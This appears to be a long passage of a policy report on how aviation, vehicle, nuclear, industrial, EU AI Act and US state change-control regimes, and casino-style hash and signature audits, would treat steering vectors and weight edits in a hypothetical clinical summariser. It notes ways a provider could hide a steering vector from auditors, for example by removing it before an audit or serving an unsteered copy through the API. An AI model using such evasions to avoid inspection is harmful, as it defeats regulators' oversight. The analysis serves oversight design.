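EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA drafted its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, including systems built with supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific fields of aviation. Neither proposal binds makers until it becomes a final measure.

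The industry standard that would supply much of the detail is also late. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint document, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment in August 2025. That month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target date for a supporting report.

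EASA's earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers models that the maker trains in advance and freezes before approval, and ED-324 is based on the same assumption. No final rule appears to require all aviation AI to be frozen before deployment, but a model that kept learning in flight would fall outside both documents, and its maker would have no agreed route to approval.

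A frozen model can't learn in service, but its maker can still release a new version through change control. A fixed steering vector is therefore compatible with a frozen model if the approved configuration includes it. A vector that the software recalculated from recent flights would not be compatible, even though the weight file would never change.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report dated June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence. The UK CAA has consulted on a special condition for these systems, which draws on the first issue of EASA's concept paper.

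### Road vehicles: UN Regulation No 156

Car makers in the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries need approval for each vehicle type before they sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156*, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, extends this system to software updates. It covers updates that a workshop installs by cable as well as those sent over the air.

The manufacturer needs approval for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks, delivers and records updates. A certificate for the system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer also needs approval for the vehicle type, which must be able to receive updates safely.

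Before releasing each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects a type-approved system, changes a value that the approval relied on, or adds or enables a function that was absent when the authority approved the vehicle. The manufacturer must also identify other systems that depend on the updated one, and verify and validate the new software, though the regulation doesn't prescribe a standard set of re-tests. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it records its assessment and releases the update.

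The regulation's definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so raising the steering strength of a language model installed in a car would count as one. Whether the update needed approval would depend on what the model did. Making a music assistant more talkative probably wouldn't affect any type-approved characteristic, but changing a model that issued braking commands probably would.

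The manufacturer assigns the approved software an identifier, the RXSWIN, for each UN regulation concerned. In an example from UL Solutions, a testing company, the identifier for a car's steering system under UN Regulation No 79 starts with "RX79", followed by a number for the software version. Inspectors can read the RXSWIN from the vehicle, and the manufacturer has to keep a register of the software versions it covers. The register includes checksums or hashes, so an authority can compare the files in the car with those on record.

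The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. If its engineers decide that a modification doesn't affect the approval, two cars can show the same RXSWIN but run different software. An inspector looking for an undeclared steering vector would therefore also need the register and the hashes, and the hashes would have to cover the file that contains the vector.

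The manufacturer must protect updates and software identifiers (RXSWINs) against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its earlier version or enter a safe state. A paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the regulation's newer 01 series of amendments as requiring an RXSWIN for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses during updates, unless it plans no updates for that system. In April 2026, a UN working group was still discussing which regulations should use RXSWINs (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

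### Nuclear plants: the eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59

Every US nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and evaluates possible accidents. The plant's operator, or licensee, keeps the report up to date. The federal regulation *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR) lets the licensee change the plant or procedures described in the report without first getting approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the change meets certain criteria.

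The licensee first screens the proposal. A modification counts as a change if it affects "a design function, method of performing or controlling the function", or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform as intended. If it does, the licensee evaluates it against eight criteria. It must obtain a license amendment before making a change that would:

1. make an accident evaluated in the report more than minimally more frequent;
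2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of an evaluated accident;
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material; or
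8. depart from a method of evaluation described in the report.

A change that requires an amendment to the plant's technical specifications also needs approval. For every other evaluated change, the licensee writes down why no amendment is necessary and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The licensee keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. Re-test requirements come from the plant's quality-assurance rules, not from the criteria. Those rules subject a design change to controls comparable to those for the original design.

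Reactors rely on redundant safety systems so that one can work if another fails. Digital equipment is harder to evaluate because controllers that run the same faulty program can fail at the same moment, which engineers call a software common cause failure. Mechanical pumps, by contrast, may wear out at different times.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote guidance on applying the eight criteria to digital changes. The NRC endorsed the May 2020 version, with additions, in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*. A February 2020 draft of the guidance, *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications*, explains how to screen changes. Installing software doesn't by itself make a change adverse, but most digital changes to redundant safety systems are adverse. A change that uses a simple device may not be adverse if the device has few functions, a long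 operating history and a design that engineers can test comprehensively.

If the change goes on to evaluation, engineers assess the likelihood of a software common cause failure from the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. They need to conclude that such a failure is much less likely than the single failures in the safety report. The draft advises against using this method when replacing the system that shuts down the reactor or the systems that respond to an accident.

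A licensee also can't rely on gaps in its earlier analysis. In response to a public comment, the NRC objected to the argument that a malfunction can't have a different result if no earlier safety analysis exists for comparison. This matters for language models because developers often haven't analysed a particular failure before. If nobody had studied how version 1.0 of the summariser could omit an allergy, that would be no evidence that version 1.1 omits allergies in the same way.

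If a model summarised alarms for a plant's operators, shortening its summaries would resemble replacing instantaneous readings with averages over time, which the institute gives as an example of a potentially adverse change. In both cases the equipment may be sound, but operators see different information. If every control room used the same vector, it could cause the same omission in all of them, and a second copy of the model would offer no protection.

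The NRC proposed two changes to these rules in July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), licensees could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of evaluation without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models and simulations. Risk estimates would help little with a language model unless the licensee had credible figures for how often the model failed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the reforms, lists 29 December 2026 as the final rule's publication date.

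### Industrial software: IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial processes safe, such as a controller that shuts a valve when pressure rises. Part 3 covers software. The standard is not a law, but companies are often expected to follow it by customers and assessors or under national rules. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 requires the greatest reduction in risk.

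Clause 7.8 of the 2010 edition governs modifications. Work begins only after someone authorises a request that states the reason for the change and the hazards it may affect. The company then analyses how the change affects safety and decides which earlier stages of development it must repeat. If the change does affect safety, engineers return to the appropriate stage and redo the later ones. They document the analysis, the re-tests and the software's configuration history, which identifies the installed version.

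The amount of re-verification grows with the SIL. At every level, the standard highly recommends an impact analysis and re-verification of the changed module. A company that omits a highly recommended technique must justify the omission. The standard recommends re-verifying other affected modules at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2. It makes no recommendation on revalidating the complete system at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SILs 3 and 4. Regression validation, in which engineers repeat selected earlier tests, is an alternative at every level, so even a company working at SIL 4 may choose not to revalidate everything. The quality of regression validation depends on the impact analysis, which is used to select the tests.

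The table compares the four regimes.

| Regime | Approval trigger | Required analysis | Re-test scope | Version identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: Part 21 and DO-178C | Every change needs approval. Vetted companies can approve minor changes, while major ones generally go to the authority | Classification and software change impact analysis | All parts of the software that the change affects, with methods that depend on the level | Part number and Software Configuration Index |
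| Road vehicles: UN R156 | Manufacturer finds that an update affects type approval | Effects on approved systems, values and functions, and on dependent systems | Validation of the update, plus any tests the authority needs for an extension | RXSWIN, with a register of versions and hashes |
| Nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.59 | Licensee finds that a change meets any of eight criteria or alters the technical specifications | Screening, then a written evaluation | Not set by the criteria; follows quality-assurance rules | No special identifier; plant records and updated safety report |
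| Industrial software: IEC 61508-3 | Authorised internal request; outside approval depends on the sector | Impact on safety and on earlier development work | Changed and affected modules, then regression tests or complete revalidation, according to SIL | Configuration record and history |

### Tracing a rank-one edit

All four regimes assume that engineers can trace a change to the functions it affects. In conventional software they often can. Suppose a program has 900 tests, and an engineer corrects a function that converts pounds to kilograms. Three parts of the program call that function, and 40 tests exercise those parts. After rerunning those 40 and checking for indirect effects such as slower timing, the engineer can reasonably skip the other 860. Commercial tools automate much of this work. One from Parasoft compares two builds of a program, finds the changed files and selects the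 tests that use them.

The drug-name edit in the summariser is easier to locate than most software changes because it alters only one matrix, at layer 17. But every token of every note passes through that matrix, so a tool that selects tests by changed file would select every test that runs the model.

Data-flow analysis gives much the same result. The edit's push, u(vᵀx), depends on the matrix's input x at each token and is zero only if vᵀx is zero. As a toy case, let the key for the drug be (1, 1) and let v be (0.5, 0.5). At the drug's name, vᵀx is 1, so the edit applies its full push. For another drug with the input (1, 0.2), vᵀx is 0.6, so that drug receives 60% of the push. An input of (1, −1) gives 0 and receives none. Real inputs have thousands of entries, and few inputs will make vᵀx exactly zero.

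A small edit usually makes no noticeable difference to the output. But if the model gives two possible next words almost equal scores, even a small edit can reverse their order. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the summary may also differ. The engineer can trace the edit to the stream after layer 17, but has to measure how far it spreads to find which clinical facts it affects.

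Under DO-178C, a maker links each requirement to the code that implements it. A developer can write the requirement "report every allergy" for the summariser, but no particular set of weights implements it, and the edited matrix also contributes to many other behaviours. ROME's built-in limit on disturbance makes side effects less likely, but it does not identify those that remain.

Tracing still helps at the model's inputs and outputs. If the summariser can only display text, and ordinary software prevents it from changing a prescription, the edit can't alter a prescription directly, though it can still mislead the clinician who writes one. The company can also record vᵀx during tests to find the notes where the edit changes the model's activations most, and give those to clinicians first.

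The brevity vector is easier to trace in one respect, because ordinary code decides when to apply it. If that code works correctly, which an engineer can test in the usual way, the vector has no effect on notes of 1,500 words or fewer. In summaries of longer notes, the vector could still affect any fact.

### When tracing fails: testing the whole system again

A maker that can't show where a change's effects end can treat the whole model as affected and revalidate the complete system. IEC 61508-3 lists this option, and the other regimes allow for it. Revalidation treats the model as a single component and checks whether the new version still meets its requirements, so nobody has to understand how the edit works. This is a good reason to think weight edits can fit into change control.

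The time revalidation takes depends on how the maker judges the results. If the summariser's full test set has 10,000 notes and a clinician needs 15 minutes to check each summary, revalidation takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The maker could instead run both versions and ask clinicians to read only the summaries that differ. If the drug-name edit changed 3% of them, the work would fall to 75 hours. This shortcut requires version 1.0 to reproduce its own summaries exactly, which serving software doesn't always allow. It would also save little time on the brevity vector, which is meant to change every long summary.

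Ruling out rarer failures takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in 10, a tester needs about 30 representative cases with no failures. For one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. These two failure rates are the upper limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4 functions that operate only occasionally. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, including traceability, which a weight edit lacks.

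Full revalidation also covers only what the maker thought to test. If the 10,000 notes include no patient taking two drugs with similar names, rerunning the model on all of them won't reveal that the edit makes it confuse the two.

A company could reduce the cost by combining several interventions in one quarterly release and revalidating once. But clinicians would then work with an outdated drug name for up to three months, even though the appeal of a weight edit was that engineers could correct the name in an afternoon.

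## When AI law treats a modified model as a new one

The EU's AI Act has two tests for when a modification creates new legal duties. For a high-risk system, such as many medical devices, the test is whether an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or purpose. For a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside a product, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computation the modifier used. A steering vector could easily meet the first test but will almost never meet the second. California and New York largely let the developer decide.

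### Substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places strict duties on AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, and on AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and education. Before releasing such a system, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

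These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 3(23), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which it was assessed.

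The definition refers to a change to the system and doesn't mention weights, so adding a steering vector, a rank-one edit or a new system prompt counts as a change. Whether the change is substantial depends on its effects and on what the provider planned.

The Act's preamble is slightly broader than the article. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect the compliance" of a system, such as a new operating system or software architecture, while the article requires that compliance "is affected". Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a provider could argue that a vector that might have caused harm, but didn't, falls outside the definition. The provider would need test results to support that argument.

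*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, connects the definition to the EU's general product rules. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series it belongs to. Broadly, under the Commission's non-binding Blue Guide to those rules, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

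The Blue Guide also says a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. This helps less when the modification is a weight edit than when it is a replacement battery, because a weight edit's effects are hard to trace.

As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE proposes that they include criteria based on changed behaviour, a typology of technical changes, and lists of examples that do and don't count as substantial modifications. Its typology covers fine-tuning, distillation and "unlearning interventions" but doesn't mention activation steering. The proposed criteria would still cover steering if it significantly changed a system's accuracy, bias or robustness.

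### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 43*) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. It exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plan. But the exemption is worded for systems that "continue to learn" after release, so it may not cover a model with a fixed steering vector, which does not learn.

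Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and Article 3(23) excludes from that definition any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. This text better supports a broad reading, on which a provider that plans a steering vector doesn't need the exemption for learning systems. On a narrower reading, the provider would need that exemption and wouldn't qualify for it. The narrower reading has some force, because the exemption would otherwise add little.

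CERRE also takes the broader view in a hypothetical hospital case. The provider of a program that estimates surgical risk recalibrates its model on a larger group of patients, under a plan it declared beforehand. CERRE concludes that the update probably falls outside the definition, even though the provider made it deliberately and the program did not learn by itself. CERRE is a think tank, and its reading does not bind courts or the Commission.

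The provider decides how much to include in the first assessment. A broad plan requires more testing at the start but avoids later assessments. Even with a broad plan, a change that creates risks beyond those in the original assessment could count as substantial.

A plan that describes a procedure needs more evidence than one that describes a fixed vector. Suppose the summariser's maker wants to recompute its brevity vector every quarter from new notes. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied a similar problem in fine-tuning by running each of 36 training set-ups 59 times, changing only the random seed. In one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several were close to chance. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of how often a procedure fails. Computing a vector usually involves less randomness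 than fine-tuning, but the plan should still require every new vector to pass the full acceptance tests.

### When someone else makes the change

Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for the modified version. The same applies to anyone who gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a hospital's own engineers added a brevity vector to the summariser and the change was substantial, the hospital would be responsible for the new conformity assessment.

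The original provider would have to help. Under the Omnibus, this help can include adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exemption suits the maker of a general chatbot but makes little sense for a summariser that was high-risk from the start.

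A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's language model also needs a written agreement with the supplier about information and technical access. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the Omnibus, a breach of either duty can lead to a fine.

Settings that the provider supplies are harder to classify. In another of CERRE's cases, an HR department uses a vendor's configuration screen to adjust how a hiring system ranks candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The system's risks may change even though its code and training data stay the same. A control for steering strength would raise the same question. If the summariser's maker had assessed strengths 2, 3 and 4 and let hospitals choose among them, a hospital that chose 4 would probably be using the system as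 planned, but one that found a way to set it to 6 would not.

### Documentation and logs

The technical documentation must describe any predetermined changes and the relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's life. A significant steering change therefore belongs there even if it isn't a substantial modification. The provider must also have a written procedure for managing modifications and keep the documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market.

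Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying a substantial modification. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

None of these provisions mentions steering vectors, layers or activations. A regulator could argue that a log can't make the summariser traceable unless it shows whether the vector was active for each note. That is a sensible interpretation, but the text doesn't settle it. A provider could record only "version 1.1" beside each summary and claim to have complied. If it also deleted its logs after six months, an inspector investigating a complaint made in the eighth month would have the change record but no log of the note in question.

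The AI Act may end up imposing fewer duties on medical devices than on other high-risk systems. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In those cases, the Omnibus allows it to limit the AI Act's duties, including those on documentation, logging and modifications by third parties.

### The summariser under the EU definition

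Suppose version 1.0 of the hospital summariser reaches the EU market in September 2028 and device law requires an independent body to assess it. The summariser would then be high-risk. Real note-summarising software may be harder to classify. The European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May.

If the company declares the steering in advance, its initial assessment covers the brevity vector at strengths 2, 3 and 4, the rule that the vector applies only to notes of more than 1,500 words, and the acceptance tests. The technical documentation lists the vector as a predetermined change. When the company later turns the vector on at strength 4 and the system passes the tests, then on the broader reading of the Act the company needs no new conformity assessment, because it planned the change. It must still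 update its documentation and continue monitoring. The plan would no longer cover the change if the company raised the strength to 6 or the steered model failed a test.

Without a declaration, the company has to examine the vector's effects. The intended purpose probably hasn't changed, because the program still summarises notes for clinicians. But the Act defines intended purpose partly through the provider's instructions and sales material, so the answer could differ if the company had promised complete summaries. Compliance is the bigger concern. If the instructions for version 1.0 state that summaries retain 97% of key facts and version 1.1 retains 93%, the stated accuracy is no longer true and clinicians are more likely to miss something, so the vector is probably a substantial modification. If version 1.1 also retained 97% and dropped no more allergies than before, the company could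 reasonably treat the vector as a routine update.

The same vector can therefore require a new assessment in one case and not in the other, even though patients receive identical summaries. The cases differ because somebody examined the steered model before approval in only one of them. The drug-name edit needs its own analysis unless the company declared that too. Correcting a name should improve accuracy, but the company would have to show that the edit didn't damage the handling of other drugs.

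A declared change to one system can still worsen the performance of others that use its output. In CERRE's hospital case, recalibrating the program that estimates surgical risk alters the scores that two other programs receive. One of these warns staff when patients deteriorate after surgery, and its performance may fall even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if a discharge-planning program read the summariser's output, shorter summaries could make it perform worse, and neither maker would necessarily have made a substantial modification to its own system.

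The result also depends on when version 1.0 was first sold. Under the Omnibus, a product on the market before 2 August 2028 stays outside the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes its design. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the maker of an older summariser added a steering vector that made it less accurate, all the high-risk duties could begin to apply. This gives the maker a reason to describe the vector as a minor setting. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

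### The compute test for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data, among other things. The Act doesn't specify exactly when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one.

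Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the obligations of general-purpose model providers, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

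A rough calculation shows how far below the threshold an internal intervention falls. Suppose the summariser uses a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running the model takes about two. Suppose the company computes its brevity vector from 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. For the drug-name edit, it runs the model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text to collect the statistics for ROME. The search for the new value adds comparatively little computation.

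| Work | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the one-third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
| One-third criterion | 5 trillion, if used for training | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Brevity vector | 500,000 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | One 30-millionth |
| Drug-name edit | 100 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | One 150,000th |

The edit uses only about 1/20,000 of the computation in even the lower fixed threshold. These figures don't depend on what the intervention does. A vector that stopped a model from refusing requests for help with biological weapons would take about as much computation as one that shortened summaries.

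The Commission chose compute for practical reasons. It did not want every modification to create a new provider, and compute is a single number that companies can estimate before they start work. Compute also tends to rise with capability when developers train larger models on more data. The Commission acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications at the time would reach the threshold.

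These reasons are fair for a large retraining run, but they don't apply to steering, which changes how a model uses abilities it already has. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that an intervention that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but a company reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect that. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

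The one-third criterion may change, and because it appears only in guidelines, the European Commission could revise it without secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of a compute threshold among the Commission's plans, but this more likely concerns the threshold at which the Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk. The Commission can change that threshold through secondary legislation, according to its questions and answers.

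The criterion does not affect whether a high-risk product has changed substantially. The summariser's maker could fall far short of the criterion for becoming a model provider and still need a new conformity assessment. Regardless of the criterion, the original developer remains the provider when it steers its own model and must keep the model's documentation up to date.

### State laws in the US

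California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The summariser's model used about 1/140 of the threshold, so SB 53 would not apply to it.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

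SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Steering could count as a substantial modification if a developer's criterion referred to changed behaviour or risk, but probably wouldn't if it referred to additional training. Even when steering counts, the developer doesn't have to disclose the vector, the layer or the strength. SB 53 requires no independent audit and gives outside auditors no right to inspect weights, serving code or logs. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations and could try to obtain such evidence in an investigation or lawsuit.

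New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it also uses the concept of a substantially modified frontier model, so the same uncertainty about steering arises. A new specialist office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and receive their incident reports, but a duty to report is much narrower than a right for the office's staff to examine a running model.

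Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. None has taken place yet, so it is too early to know how auditors will treat steering or how much access they will get. If they check a developer against its own safety framework, steering will matter mainly where the framework mentions it. An auditor who sees only policies and reports could confirm that a developer has a rule about substantial modifications, but not that it applied the rule to a particular steering vector. To check that, the auditor would need at least the change logs, and preferably the weights and serving code too. Examining the running model would not be enough, because a developer could remove a vector shortly before the audit.

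### Powers of inspection in the EU

The EU AI Act gives inspectors more explicit access to high-risk systems. National authorities can obtain the documentation and data sets and request the logs. They can also demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a medical device, the independent body that assesses conformity can request the trained model "including its relevant parameters" once it has exhausted other reasonable means. Those parameters include the weights and arguably a steering vector, though the latter isn't explicit in the Act.

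The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider, and it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do so if that information is insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risks. The Commission's *Article 92* page describes access through programming interfaces (APIs) or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

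The European Union's implementing regulation on these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. It requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it wants. The law firm CMS understood the earlier draft to allow access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and source code. Commenting on the draft, the industry group CCIA Europe called for stronger protection of model security and of providers' rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026).

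It is less clear how far these powers reach into a running service, because Article 92 concerns the model, and a steering vector may sit in separate serving code. If the Commission tests through an API, it sees the outputs of whatever the provider has connected to it, which might be an unsteered copy. A request for source code could reveal the code that applies a vector, but the vector's numbers may be in a data file. The Commission would do best to name the vectors, settings and live serving configuration in its request. Even then, it would need technical evidence that the files it received were the ones in use.

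The Commission has stronger powers over some complete AI systems. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The office can order access to such a system and explanations of how it works. Its officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

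These powers would not cover the summariser, because the Omnibus leaves AI in medical devices and other regulated products to national authorities. But for a developer's chatbot, they come closer to what someone inspecting steering needs. The AI Office can order the company to retain data and documents, so it could require the company to keep its old vectors, settings and logs.

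## Hashes, signatures and change logs

An auditor who has a company's model files can compare them with the certified version by hashing both, without running the model or understanding how it works. Gambling regulators and election officials already check machines this way.

### Checking an installed model

Suppose an auditor wants to compare the files on the hospital summariser's servers with version 1.0. The check has five steps:

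1. At certification, a testing laboratory hashes every file that shapes the model's behaviour. It would normally use SHA-256, a standard formula that turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
2. The laboratory lists each file's name and hash in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. On site, the auditor hashes the installed files with software that the auditor brought along.
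4. The auditor uses the laboratory's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the manifest, then compares the hashes file by file. The auditor also looks for extra files, because one of them might contain a steering vector.
5. If a hash doesn't match, the auditor rules out simple mistakes, such as using the wrong manifest, and then asks for the change record.

Without a signature on the list of hashes, someone who replaced a weight file could replace the list too. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in about a minute.

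Free software can already do most of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. One signature covers a list of files, which can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokenizer. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the maker doesn't need to repackage the model. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures whenever someone uploads a model to a public hub, deploys it in an application or uses it to build another model.

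The standard helps users confirm that a model came from the expected publisher, but a regulator needs to confirm that the model is the version it approved. If the summariser's maker signs version 1.1, the signature will verify whether or not the regulator approved that version. The regulator therefore has to sign the manifest itself or keep its own copy of the hashes. The signature covers only the files listed in the manifest, so if an engineer sets the steering strength in the command that starts the server, checking the hashes won't detect it.

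### Quantisation and other conversions

A file's hash can change even when the model behaves almost identically. The most common reason is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A simple scheme might round weights to the nearest 0.01, so that 0.5237 becomes 0.52. Nearly every stored number changes, and nothing in the new hash shows that the file came from the certified one.

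Splitting a large file into smaller ones also changes the hashes, without changing any weights. Rewriting a file's header, the descriptive information at the start, can do the same. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for editing weight files that does not preserve custom header information. An auditor can avoid these false alarms by hashing the numbers in each matrix separately. This also helps to locate a real change. After the drug-name edit, only the hash of one matrix at layer 17 would differ.

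That method doesn't work for quantisation, which changes the numbers themselves. The auditor could quantise the certified file again, using the same tool and settings, and compare the result with the installed file. This works only if the tool gives exactly the same output every time.

It would be safer for the laboratory to quantise the model before certification, then test and hash the quantised version, because quantisation can remove part of a small weight edit. If the drug-name edit raises a weight from 0.5237 to 0.5243, both values round to 0.52 and the change to that weight disappears.

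### Signature checks on gambling machines

Slot machine makers submit their software to a testing laboratory before a casino can use it. One laboratory, GLI, calculates what the industry calls a signature (in effect a hash) from the compiled program. According to GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a regulator can then calculate the signature of a machine on the casino floor and compare the two. In the Missouri Code of State Regulations, *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires machines to have a port that lets a state agent do this without opening the locked compartment that holds the program.

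Maine's *Chapter 19-A* (2025) requires the laboratory to provide a signature for every critical program file, using tools that the state's gambling board has approved. Maine accepts CRC-32 as a formula for computing these signatures. CRC-32 has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a programmer can easily construct a different file with the same value. It detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, so an AI regulator should require SHA-256 or something equally strong.

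A dishonest operator could program a machine to store the correct hash and report it whenever the machine is checked. The Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission's *Central computer system; software validation* (2025) makes this harder. A central computer checks each machine when it joins the system, and a machine that fails can't go into play until someone intervenes. The central computer keeps either a full copy of the approved software or at least five precalculated answers per game, which it replaces every day. Each answer is calculated from the file and a random number called a seed, so the machine's answer can't be prepared in advance.

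*Verification of Critical Game Software*, from Ontario's gambling regulator (AGCO), lets the operator or the regulator demand a check at any time. The check might compare the software with a protected master list. Software that fails must stop safely, and the result goes into a report that nobody can alter.

States differ in what they exempt from these checks. Nevada's standards have excluded graphics and sound from the check made when a machine loads its program into memory. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2025), a December draft, would remove that exclusion. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Integrity of the control program* already requires checks on video and sound storage, even where it isn't critical to security. The Indiana Gaming Commission treats as critical any file it decides may influence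 play, results, accounting or security.

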